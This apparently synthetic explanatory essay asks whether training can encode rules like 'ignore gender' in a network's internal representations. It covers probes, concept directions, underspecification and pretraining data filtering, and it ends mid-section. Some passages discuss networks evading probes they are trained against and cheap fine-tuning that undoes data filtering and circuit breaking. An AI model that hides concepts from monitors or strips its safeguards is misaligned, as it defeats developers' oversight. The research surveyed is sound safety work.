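# Whether training can encode human constraints in a neural network's internal representations

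## What it means for a rule to be represented inside a neural network

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which an algorithm adjusts during training to reduce the network's errors on examples. Developers also want the network to obey rules, such as that a chatbot should not help build weapons or that a lending model should not consider an applicant's race. No line of code in the network corresponds to such a rule, so the network can only acquire it through training. Testers can check whether the network obeys the rule on the inputs they try, but it is harder to tell whether training has changed what the network computes internally. This matters because a network can obey the rule on every test input for reasons that don't hold for other inputs.

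An employer might use a neural network to score résumés, under the rule that the network must not use the applicant's gender. *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (2021) recounts that Amazon drew criticism in 2018 for a screening tool that had reportedly learned from past hiring data to favour men. The California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) describes rules under which an employer may break state law by using an automated system that harms applicants on the basis of gender. The rule has to be translated several times to get from the sentence "do not use gender" to the arithmetic that scores an applicant, and each translation can lose some of its meaning.

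### From a sentence to a measurement

Suppose the women who apply for a job average two years less experience than the men, and the screener rewards experience. Women then get lower scores on average. Whether the screener has "used gender" depends on what the employer meant. Under the US doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it disproportionately disadvantages a protected group, but the employer can defend the gap by showing that it comes from job-related criteria.

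*PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) turns that line into quantities an auditor can estimate. It starts with the total effect of gender on the score, E[Y₁] − E[Y₀], which is the average score if every applicant had one gender minus the average if every applicant had the other. Part of this effect may be direct. The rest runs through things that gender influences, and the paper separates what passes through education and experience from what passes through name and address. The total alone can mislead. If women lose six points through their names and gain six through stronger degrees, the total effect is zero, and an auditor who compares only average scores will find nothing wrong.

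Once the employer has chosen an interpretation, someone can write an operational constraint, which is a rule for how the system may act, stated so that someone can check whether the system followed it. An example is "Swapping the name and pronouns on a résumé must not move its score by more than one point in a hundred." This is narrower than the sentence it came from, since it leaves out the women's college, the career break and the hobby. Yu and colleagues simplify their data in a similar way, reducing an address to a US state and a work history to a number of years, and they note that the routes could be sorted in other ways.

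Training requires numbers, so the developer must also choose a proxy, which is the label, classifier, reward or concept direction that stands in for the constraint. (Yu and colleagues use "proxy" differently, for names and addresses that stand in for gender.) *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* covers options ranging from deleting names and email addresses, to deleting words such as "waitress" and features that predict gender, to removing a gender component from word vectors. Each catches cues that the others miss. A proxy can also introduce errors into training. For example, if a classifier treats "nurse" as a sign that the applicant is a woman, the penalty applies to nursing experience.

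### From a signal to weights and activations

Developers can use the proxy in several ways. Data curation means removing, adding, labelling, rewriting or ordering training data. A loss constraint is a limit on a measured quantity, such as the average score gap, that training must stay within while it improves the main objective. An auxiliary objective is an extra term that developers add to the main objective, here one that acts on the network's internal numbers or is computed from them. Whichever method they choose, gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, the measured error, at that moment.

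Much can be lost at this point. The loss averages over many examples, so a rare kind of résumé barely affects it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a penalty of finite strength does not necessarily enforce its limit exactly, but it puts more weight on underspecification. Training does not favour either of two features that lower the loss equally well, so if gender predicts past hiring decisions as well as skill does, nothing in the training signal favours skill.

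A language model receives its training signal in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers to make the better one more probable relative to the worse. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this without a separate reward model. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training raises the probability of those that earn a high reward. All of these stages can change the same weights, so a later stage can undo changes made by an earlier one.

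If anything in the trained network holds the rule, it is the way the weights jointly process an input, not any particular weight. This processing shows up in the activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces for a given input. If a layer produces 4,000 numbers, each résumé becomes a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, called the layer's representation space. Although the weights stay fixed after training, the activations change with every résumé, and an unusual résumé can land in a region of the space that no training example reached.

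### Concepts as directions

A single coordinate of an activation seldom corresponds to one human concept, so researchers often work with the linear representation hypothesis, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their survey of research on network internals. The hypothesis holds that each concept has a concept direction, a direction in representation space along which activations change when the concept is present. An activation is then roughly a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present: h(x) ≈ Σ αᵢφᵢ. The strong version of the hypothesis covers all concepts, and the weak version covers only some. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as useful but only approximate, because some concepts appear to lie along curves or to spread over several interacting subspaces. A layer may also hold more concepts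 than it has dimensions, in which case their directions cannot all be at right angles. This overlap is called entanglement, and it means that changing one concept disturbs another.

The simplest way to find a concept direction is the difference of means. To get a direction for gender, a developer might average the network's activations over résumés that mention a women's organisation, then subtract the average over résumés that don't. If the averages are (3, 5) and (3, 0), the direction is (0, 5). But if the résumés that mention such an organisation also show more experience, the averages might be (4, 5) and (3, 0), and the direction the developer labels "gender" would be (1, 5), which partly reflects experience.

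A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept from a network's activation vector z. It computes q(z) = ⟨z, v⟩ + b, where ⟨z, v⟩ is the sum of the products of the matching coordinates of z and v. Researchers keep the network frozen and fit v and b so that q is high when the concept is present and low when it is absent. They often score the probe by AUROC, which measures how well it separates the two classes; 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. If the network is trained further, its activations shift, and the old probe may classify them incorrectly. A refitted probe is trained afresh on the changed network.

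### Expression and reliance

Fel and colleagues distinguish two properties that people conflate when they casually describe a model as "using gender". Expression is the degree to which a concept is present in the model's activations or outputs. Reliance is how much the model's output would change if the concept changed.

A network can represent a concept without using it, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose a network that screens applicants has one coordinate for qualifications and another for gender cues, and computes a score as a weighted sum of the two, which engineers call a readout. With readout weights (2, 0), an applicant with activation (3, 5) scores 2×3 + 0×5 = 6. The gender concept is strongly present but does not affect the score, which would still be 6 if the 5 were 50. With weights (2, 1), an applicant with activation (3, 0) also scores 2×3 + 1×0 = 6. Gender is absent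 from this input, but the score would respond to it if it were present, and an applicant at (3, 5) gets 11 for the same qualifications. An observer who saw only the two scores of 6 could not tell which screener ignores gender.

For a linear readout with weights w, Fel and colleagues prove that all the measures of reliance they consider are zero if and only if w is perpendicular to the concept direction v (⟨w, v⟩ = 0). The result assumes that activations vary along v.

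So it matters how the developer found v. Suppose that gender moves activations along (0, 1), that each coordinate has variance 1, and that unrelated variation gives the two a covariance of 0.5. The best least-squares probe then points along (−0.5, 1), because subtracting half the qualification coordinate cancels some of the shared noise. The readout (2, 1) is perpendicular to that probe, since 2×(−0.5) + 1×1 = 0, but it still adds a point for every unit of gender. A developer who checked reliance along the probe's direction would approve a biased screener. Fel and colleagues say that a probe finds the direction along which a concept is easiest to detect, whereas the difference of means finds the direction in which the activation moves, provided that other factors are held equal. They prefer the difference of means for specifying what a model may rely on.

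Rules differ in which property they restrict. The résumé rule restricts reliance but need not restrict expression, since a screener may register gender without using it to score candidates. A rule against producing harmful text restricts what the model expresses in its outputs, but it depends on reliance, because the model has to recognise the harm in a request and use that recognition to refuse. If a developer deleted the concept of harm from the network, the model could no longer refuse on that basis.

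### What a probe can and cannot establish

A high AUROC on held-out résumés is good evidence that a layer carries information about gender, but it doesn't show that the network uses that information. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) explains why. Researchers first train the network on its own task, then separately train the probe on the activations, without reference to that task or the network's output. In the screener with weights (2, 0), a probe could read gender perfectly from the second coordinate, which has no effect on the screener's score. The same can happen in a transformer, the design behind most language models. Each layer adds its results to a running total that later layers share, and an early layer can add information that no later layer reads.

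A probe's success can overstate the information in a network, because an expressive nonlinear probe may memorise its training examples or compute the property itself from partial information. One safeguard is a control task, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its success on the real labels is little evidence about the network. A probe's failure is also ambiguous. A linear probe that scores 0.5 shows only that a linear probe cannot read the property, which may still be present in another form. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the retina, whose signals contain the identity of the object in view but need much more processing before a linear decoder can read it.

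Baker and colleagues distinguish information that an internal state carries from information that is useful for the system's goals, information in a usable format, and information that the system uses. Linear decoding can provide evidence about the format, but decoding cannot show whether the system uses the information, because that is a causal question.

Some authors count information in a network as a representation only if the model uses it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires that activations carry information about a property, that the model use that information for its task, and that the activations could also get the property wrong. *Representation in large language models* (2025) finds the same criteria in work by Harding (2023) but leaves out the last one, arguing that a list meant to diagnose representation does not need it.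 The disagreement matters in practice. If a coordinate rises for women and also for male nurses, it is wrong about the nurses if it represents gender, but not if it represents "woman or nurse". A developer who suppresses that coordinate to enforce the résumé rule would want to know which of the two it represents.

Researchers test whether a network uses a representation by editing it and checking whether the score changes. They delete the gender component of an activation, replace it with another applicant's, or add a multiple of the concept direction, which is called steering. If the score changes, something along that direction influences the output, though entanglement may mean that the edit also disturbed something else. If the score does not change, the conclusion is weaker because, as Barez and colleagues note, a redundant copy or another pathway may preserve the behaviour.

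### Three tests of success

After training, a developer can ask whether the behaviour changed, whether the representation changed, and whether the behaviour depends on the represented rule. The test for dependence varies with the rule. If the rule is to ignore something, the network passes when editing its internal representation of that concept doesn't affect the output through any route. For a rule to refuse when something is present, editing the concept should switch the refusal on and off. A screener can pass the first kind of test without containing anything that represents the rule itself, in which case the rule is a fact about how the weights are arranged.

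Passing one test is weak evidence that a network would pass the others, as the toy screener shows. The screener starts with weights (2, 1), so an applicant at (3, 5) scores 11.

If the developer retrains only the readout, to (2, 0), the applicant's score falls to 6 and no longer depends on the gender coordinate, but the activation is still (3, 5). A probe could read gender as easily as before, so anyone who expected gender to disappear from the activation would report a failure, although the rule never required that. The corrected screener may even show a gender gap in average scores if qualifications differ between the groups. Whether that gap violates the rule depends on which reading of the rule the employer chooses.

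Suppose instead that the developer removes every gender cue from the résumés used in further training and in testing. The activations for those résumés become (3, 0), their scores become 6, and the screener passes any behavioural test on them. Training doesn't correct the gender weight, because that weight now multiplies zero, so it stays at 1. If a single gender cue remains in a résumé during deployment, the score returns to 11.

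The developer might instead penalise the gender coordinate. If training then halves the coordinate from 5 to 2.5 and doubles its readout weight from 1 to 2, the representation changes but the score stays at 2×3 + 2×2.5 = 11.

A model's behavior can also depend on its internal representation of a concept without complying with the rule. For example, a chatbot might refuse whenever an internal harmfulness value exceeds 10, while real requests for weapons advice raise that value to 6 at most. Its refusals depend on the concept, because manually setting the value to 12 would make it refuse, but it would still answer every real request for weapons advice.

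### What the optimist and the sceptic assume

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* states the optimistic case clearly. Goodfire develops interpretability tools, and its researchers also wrote the paper by Fel and colleagues, so the two are not independent sources. Goodfire proposes breaking a network into parts with recognisable meanings, seeing which parts a training example would strengthen, and keeping only the wanted changes. For example, a model trained on arithmetic written in pirate slang would ordinarily pick up both the arithmetic and the slang. Past hiring decisions likewise teach a model skill and prejudice together. The proposal assumes that the direction from which we can read a concept such as gender is also the one the network uses to compute its score, and that this remains true while training acts on that direction. Fel and colleagues add that larger models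 encode abstract concepts in forms that are easier to read, which would strengthen the optimistic case as models grow.

The sceptic treats the direction as a measuring instrument and expects training against it to make it unreliable. Gradient descent lowers a penalty through whatever change is easiest to reach. The network may stop using gender, or it may encode gender somewhere the probe does not measure. Fel and colleagues call the latter circumvention, a word they chose because it implies no intent to conceal. The sceptic can also point out that the direction a researcher finds may be only one of several structures through which a concept affects the output, so constraining it would not constrain the others.

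Goodfire concedes part of this. It accepts that naive training against a probe teaches the model to evade the probe, and that simply removing a concept's direction from the weight updates eventually fails because the model learns another way to express the concept. It argues that better-designed methods avoid working against what the model learns from the data. It also acknowledges a tension in using the same tools for training and checking, and suggests training with one set of interpretability techniques and testing with another. This helps to the extent that the two sets fail in different circumstances. Two linear probes on the same layer would mostly fail together, since neither can detect a concept that is no longer linearly readable there.

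## Why correct outputs do not determine the internal representation

The optimist and the sceptic disagree about what a network learns where training doesn't determine the result, so it matters how much training leaves undetermined. Networks that fit the training data equally well can compute different functions, and even those that compute the same function can have different activations.

### Different functions that fit the same data

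Suppose the training data for a résumé screener contain a core feature c, the applicant's skill, and a shortcut s, membership of a men's sports club. Each feature is 1 or 0, and the two always agree. The target score is 1 when both are 1 and 0 when both are 0. A readout that computes a·c + b·s gives a + b in the first case and 0 in the second, so it fits the data exactly whenever a + b = 1. Setting the weights (a, b) to (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5), (0, 1) or (3, −2) therefore gives zero error, both in training and on any held-out data where the two features agree.

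The solutions give different scores when the features disagree. A skilled applicant outside the club has c = 1 and s = 0 and scores a, which is 1, 0.5, 0 or 3 depending on the solution. An unskilled club member has c = 0 and s = 1 and scores b, which is 0, 0.5, 1 or −2 for the same solutions.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from cases where a shortcut carries extra information. For example, doctors sometimes draw in ink around skin lesions they judge cancerous. The ink can reflect knowledge that isn't in the photograph, so the most accurate predictor on such data has to use it, and a rule against using it lowers accuracy. When a pipeline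 is underspecified, a predictor that follows such a rule is already among the most accurate, but the pipeline doesn't favor it over the others.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was only a weak predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones.

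Another of their experiments is closer to the résumé rule. They trained five copies of the language model BERT and fine-tuned each one 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. All the resulting models agreed well with human ratings, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then tested whether each model rated a sentence about a doctor, for example, as more similar to the same sentence about a man or about a woman, and correlated the difference in ratings with the share of women in each profession. This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models, so how strongly a model followed occupational stereotypes depended heavily on a random seed.

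More data of the same kind would not help. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) points out that a model can minimise its expected loss exactly, with no error from limited data or imperfect optimisation, and still violate a requirement that the loss or the data distribution underweights. An example that separates the features would help. A single skilled applicant outside the club, correctly labelled 1, forces a = 1 and therefore b = 0.

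If no such example exists, the developer could add a penalty on b. This should not worsen the fit, since (1, 0) fits the data as well as any other solution. Fel and colleagues treat a specification as this kind of choice among equally good minimisers, and one of their tests uses bird photographs whose backgrounds always match the species. But the developer has to know which internal quantity is s, and cannot learn this from data in which c and s always agree.

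### The same function with different activations

Even training data that covered every possible input would fix only the function. Take a linear layer with activation h and a linear readout w, so that the output is wᵀh. Choose any invertible matrix A, replace h by Ah, and replace w by A⁻ᵀw. The new output is

(A⁻ᵀw)ᵀ(Ah) = wᵀA⁻¹Ah = wᵀh,

which is the old output, for every input.

The toy screener that halved its gender coordinate and doubled the matching weight was a simple case of this. In one dimension, let h = 2, w = 1 and A = 0.1. Multiplying h by A gives 0.2 and dividing w by A gives 10, so the output wh is still 2, but a penalty on h² falls from 4 to 0.04.

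In more dimensions, A can also change a vector's direction, so the gender direction v becomes Av. The old linear probe may fail, but a refitted one can match its original accuracy because A is invertible. The readout relies on the concept as much as before, since its response was wᵀv and is now (A⁻ᵀw)ᵀ(Av) = wᵀv. A developer will therefore judge this readout correctly if they recompute the difference of means after training, while using the old v may give the wrong answer. Rescaling the new direction to length one can change the size of the measured reliance, but zero reliance still measures as zero.

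Nonlinear layers remove much of this freedom. In a network W₂σ(W₁x), the function σ acts on each neuron separately. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) shows that reordering the neurons preserves the output, because W₁ can be replaced with PW₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ for any permutation matrix P. If σ is the ReLU function max(0, x), each neuron can also be scaled by a positive factor α, because max(0, αx) = α·max(0, x). The change from 2 to 0.2 therefore works in a ReLU network too. It fails for sigmoid or tanh, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes, though the sign of a tanh neuron can be flipped. With any of these functions, a general A that mixes neurons would change the output.

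Transformers also normalise the running total that their layers share. A common method, RMSNorm, divides this total by its root-mean-square size. Rotation doesn't change that size, and *ARO* (2026) uses this to show that rotating the total by any amount, along with the weights that read from it and write to it, leaves the network's function unchanged. Stretching one direction relative to another does change the function. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, adds that full rotation requires folding the normaliser's learned multipliers, one per coordinate, into neighbouring weights. If distinct multipliers are left in place, only reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs preserve the function. LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean, permits reordering and flipping all the signs together.

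Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier tokens it draws on, do allow any invertible change of basis. A head compares "query" and "key" vectors by their inner products. According to *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026), multiplying the queries by any invertible matrix A and the keys by A⁻ᵀ leaves these inner products unchanged.

Spare neurons also allow a network's internal representations to change while its outputs stay the same. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) studied networks with one hidden layer and proved that a broad class of changes that preserve a network's function reduces to adding, duplicating and scaling features. For example, a neuron whose readout weight is zero adds a feature to the activations without affecting the output. They also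 compared which inputs were represented as similar in networks that computed exactly the same function, and found that these patterns of similarity could be nearly uncorrelated.

Theiss and colleagues also found that, under certain conditions, selecting the parameters with the smallest norm leaves only one possible geometry. The scaling example illustrates this. If training penalises h² + w² while the output stays at 2, the penalty is 4 + 1 = 5 for the original pair and 0.04 + 100 = 100.04 for the rescaled pair. It is smallest when h = w = √2. With a penalty on h alone, training could keep lowering the penalty by shrinking h and enlarging w, but penalising w as well limits this.

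A language model computes the probability of each next token y from an inner product f(x)ᵀg(y), where f(x) is the final activation and g(y) is a vector for the token. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) shows that if two such models give identical probabilities everywhere and the vectors span the whole space, then f = Af′ and, relative to a reference token, g = A⁻ᵀg′, where A is an invertible matrix. The models' last layers can therefore differ only by the linear change described above.

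Real models never have exactly the same output probabilities, and a near-match guarantees far less about their internal representations than an exact match would. Nielsen and colleagues constructed pairs of models whose KL divergence, a measure of how much their probabilities differ, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The average correlation between the best-matched linear combinations of their activations never exceeded 0.001. The construction works because KL divergence barely changes when models differ on outputs to which both assign almost no probability. Ordinary training produced a milder mismatch between two image classifiers, which had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 but a correlation of 0.55. Nielsen and colleagues describe finding an equivalent of the exact result for earlier layers as an open problem.

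### What unlabelled data cannot settle

Modelling the data well does not guarantee that a network will separate concepts internally. Researchers call a representation disentangled when changing one underlying factor changes one part of the representation. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can guarantee such a representation from unlabelled data without assumptions about both the model and the data.

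Suppose two independent factors, an object's size z₁ and its brightness z₂, generate a set of images, and each follows a standard normal distribution. Then u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also independent and standard normal. A program that draws images from z could instead take u, convert it to z, and draw the same images with the same frequencies. A representation with one coordinate for size and one for brightness is disentangled with respect to z but entangled with respect to u, and the images alone give no basis for choosing between z and u.

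The theorem extends this beyond the normal distribution. For any two or more independent factors z with a probability density, there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, but every component of f(z) depends on every component of z (∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere). Locatello and colleagues note that the theorem covers arbitrary data, and that real data may have structure that a suitable model can exploit.

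They then trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven data sets. The choice of training objective explained on average 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Objective and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. They also found that a rule written as a penalty can constrain something other than the representation people use. Most of the methods discouraged correlation between the coordinates of codes sampled at random around a mean, but users take the mean as the representation. As the penalty grew stronger, correlation in the sampled codes generally fell while correlation in the means generally rose, except with a method that penalised the means directly.

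Supervision adds information that the images lack. Size labels favour z₁ over u₁, since u₁ also varies with brightness. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists other sources, including the environment a sample came from, paired observations and interventions. The usual aim is to recover each factor up to reordering and an invertible rescaling, Zⱼ = ψⱼ(Z*π₍ⱼ₎), where Z* holds the true factors and π reorders them. For the résumé rule, pairs of résumés that differ only in gender cues would be especially useful, because the difference between their activations isolates what those cues change.

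The theorem therefore does not apply to gender when the developer has gender labels. The labels must still vary separately from experience, or they will reflect both gender and experience, as the difference of means did.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Some differences between networks are more than a change of coordinates. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues compared two networks that drew almost the same picture of a skull. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. Each picture was drawn by a small network that turned a pixel's position into a colour. Kumar and colleagues trained the second network, which had the same architecture but new random starting weights, to reproduce the skull by gradient descent. Since the picture shows the output for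 every pixel position, the two networks behaved almost identically on the whole input space.

The two networks' internal representations were very different. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in early layers and persisted, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the mouth and eyes. The trained network showed no such symmetry until its output layer. Varying some single weights in the bred network changed the mouth and left the rest of the skull intact, whereas varying single weights in the trained network distorted the picture incoherently.

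Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the information behind one concept is split into disconnected pieces, and entangled because functions that ought to be independent interfere with each other. They hypothesise that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce it. The disorder remained when they tried an alternative basis to check whether the trained network would look orderly in another coordinate system. It also remained when they varied the weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of basis.

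If the hypothesis holds for a résumé screener, the screener might infer gender from first names through one mechanism and from club memberships through another, which would support the sceptic's worry about constraining a single direction. Behavioural tests might not reveal the problem. The two skull networks differ mainly in how they respond to changes in their weights, and later stages of training change the weights. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general case as representations that are equivalent on observed data but differ under intervention.

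The evidence for large models is much weaker. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three trials out of three, but got the same sum wrong each time for chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests separate adding mechanisms, but a single unreliable one could also fail more often with some nouns. GPT-4 got such sums right, and Kumar and colleagues say they cannot tell whether its mechanisms had merged or only covered more cases. They also leave open whether training on many skulls instead of one would produce a unified representation.

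Gradient descent also need not produce fractured solutions. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained one network to compress and reconstruct another's activations, and added a term to the other network's loss that rewarded activations that could be reconstructed. On a Picbreeder butterfly, this term barely changed the output but made the activations follow the butterfly's symmetry more closely. The same idea helped a transformer learn division modulo 97, a task where networks typically fit their training examples long before they can solve new ones. In the median comparison, the transformer reached 99% accuracy on new problems in about a twelfth of the steps it needed without the added term. An auxiliary objective can therefore change how a network organises a solution, although this one favours regularity in general and does not tie any part of the network to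 a concept that people have named.

### What training tends to choose

Most of the arguments above concern which solutions exist, but a developer cares about which ones training reaches. Architectures and optimisers favour some solutions over others, a tendency known as inductive bias, and there is evidence that it often favours readable ones.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, generated token sequences from five hidden processes running in parallel. The transformer received only the combined tokens, with no indication that there were five processes. Tracking every joint state would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately would take 10. After training, about 10 dimensions held 95% of the variance in the activations, and the processes occupied separate subspaces at right angles to each other. When the researchers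 made the processes depend on each other, so that separate tracking lost accuracy, the networks still represented them separately at first and moved away from this only gradually. Nothing in the loss specified separate subspaces, though the data were synthetic.

Nielsen and colleagues found that wider networks learned more similar representations in a small classification task. Sweeney found that fine-tuned descendants of the same base model kept between 96.2% and 100% of their coordinates in place, so ordinary further training seems to relabel few coordinates even though it could relabel more. Fel and colleagues also cite a finding that larger models encode abstract concepts more readably. Given these results, it is reasonable to look for a concept direction in a large model and to expect to find a usable one.

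The favoured solution may not obey the rule. In the screener example, skill c and club membership s are identical in training, so gradient descent from a = b = 0 gives their weights identical updates, and both end at 0.5. If an earlier layer instead encodes membership at twice the size, as 2s, the readout fits whenever a + 2b = 1, and gradient descent from zero reaches the solution with the smallest weights, a = 0.2 and b = 0.4. Membership then contributes 0.8 of a club member's score, and a skilled applicant outside the club gets 0.2, because the inductive bias favours the feature with the larger signal.

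The problem also persisted when D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger classifier pretrained on a much bigger image collection. Accuracy on ordinary images rose to 86.2%, again with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points across copies, but the standard deviation on images with altered contrast was still 1.9 points.

The reply therefore shows that readable concept directions are common enough to be worth using, which the existence arguments alone might have cast doubt on. It doesn't show that a model's output depends on those directions, or depends only on them. Most of the evidence also comes from networks whose training didn't reward moving the representation of the measured concept, so it doesn't answer the sceptic's point about training against a probe.

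## Filtering the training data

A developer who does not want a network to learn something can leave it out of the training data. Filtering happens before training and adds no penalty to the loss, which avoids the sceptic's worry that gradient descent could lower such a penalty by moving a concept elsewhere in the network. But a filter acts only on data, so the developer has to translate a constraint on the model's behaviour into a rule about which data to exclude.

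### How a filter works

The developer first defines the unwanted domain. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted a language model that lacked knowledge useful for biological weapons. They used a fairly harmless stand-in, "biothreat proxy knowledge". They measured it with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test by subject experts on biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. In effect, their constraint was a low score on this test. They say that drawing the line for a real product would be harder, and they did not attempt it.

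The developer next needs labelled examples. WMDP had already sorted 24,453 papers into the unwanted domain and 66,360 into general biology. A classifier trained only on papers may miss the same facts in a news story, so O'Brien and colleagues had one language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and had a larger one label about 75,000 web documents. The developer then trains a classifier on the labels, uses it to score every document in the corpus, deletes those that score above a chosen threshold, and trains the network on the rest. The classifier is the proxy here, and its mistakes leave unwanted documents in the training data or remove harmless ones.

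Lowering the classifier's threshold removes more unwanted documents but also more harmless ones. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 documents belong to the unwanted domain. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags 900 documents, 800 of them unwanted. Its precision, the share of flagged documents that are unwanted, is 800/900, or 89%. Its recall, the share of unwanted documents that it flags, is 800/1,000, or 80%, so the network still trains on the other 200. At a threshold of 0.01, the classifier might flag 5,000 documents, 980 of them unwanted. Recall rises to 98%, and the network trains on only 20 unwanted documents. But precision falls to 20%, and the developer discards 4,020 harmless documents instead of 100.

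O'Brien and colleagues favored recall over precision. Their first stage keeps any document that contains fewer than two terms from a 6,178-term blocklist, which clears about 92% of the main corpus with little computation. On a test set in which roughly a third of the documents were unwanted, the blocklist had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. Precision must be lower on the web at large, where the domain is rare. The blocklist flagged 8.42% of the main corpus, but only 0.94% was removed when a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 checked the flagged documents. If that classifier was right, about one flagged document in nine deserved removal. For most of their two-stage filters, they lowered the threshold to 0.0105, which removed about 5% of the documents in the last phase of training, compared with 2% at 0.5. Even the most compute-intensive version of the pipeline added less than 1% to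 the compute used for training.

The lost documents matter more when the developer has little data to spare. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a small sample of Common Crawl, a scrape of the web, and on versions of it cleaned by standard quality filters. Models with at least 330 million parameters, trained for long enough, did best on the uncleaned sample. They even improved when given extra documents with shuffled words. Mohri and colleagues studied filters for quality, not safety, but their results suggest that low precision can hurt a model's performance when data are scarce. The results also give a reason to worry about recall, since a model that can learn from shuffled documents may learn a good deal from the few unwanted ones the filter misses.

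### Leaving out a body of knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered data and the others on data filtered in various ways.

On WMDP-Bio, always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, so the researchers dropped the 405 questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the model with the strictest filter scored 35%, where chance is 25%. The researchers also tested the models without showing them the options together, by comparing the probability the model assigned to each answer. On that test, the unfiltered model scored 36% and the strictly filtered one scored 24%, which is about chance. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the strictest filter lowered the score by less than two points.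 A gentler filter, which let the classifier keep some documents that would otherwise have been removed in the last phase of training, barely lowered it.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, so the researchers also tried to restore the filtered knowledge by fine-tuning the models on papers from the unwanted domain. The filtered models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards that developers add after pretraining. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a model so that its activations on harmful text point at right angles to its original ones. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores, presumably because those models had little hidden knowledge for unrelated training to uncover.

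The result changed when the researchers supplied the missing information in the prompt. They had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and asked each question with and without its abstract. With the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. Models with circuit breaking tended to fail even with the abstract, because the method interferes with how the model processes such text, whatever its source. No model withstood the combination of fine-tuning and a supplied passage.

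Later work casts doubt on the filter's resistance to fine-tuning. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost under 100 dollars, given a suitable dataset. O'Brien and colleagues had themselves conceded that 300 million tokens is not very much, but hoped that the dataset would be the main obstacle, since the WMDP tests and data cost more than 200,000 dollars to make. The dispute is therefore about whether the removed material is hard to obtain, which it isn't for proteins. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict amino acids the way language models predict words. This reduced performance on viral proteins more in larger models, up to 3 billion parameters, but fine-tuning on the removed sequences,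 most of which are public, restored that performance for less than 80 dollars.

How long a model takes to relearn something also depends on factors other than what the filter removed. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, showed that changing the weights without changing what each model computes can shrink or reverse the filtered models' measured advantage. The result also depends on how relearning is measured. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents from the training data of a model with about a billion parameters. After fine-tuning on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, the model predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. This may overstate how fast the facts came back, because a model can get better at predicting papers by picking up their style, but 100,000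 tokens is still far fewer than 300 million.

### Filtering words within a document

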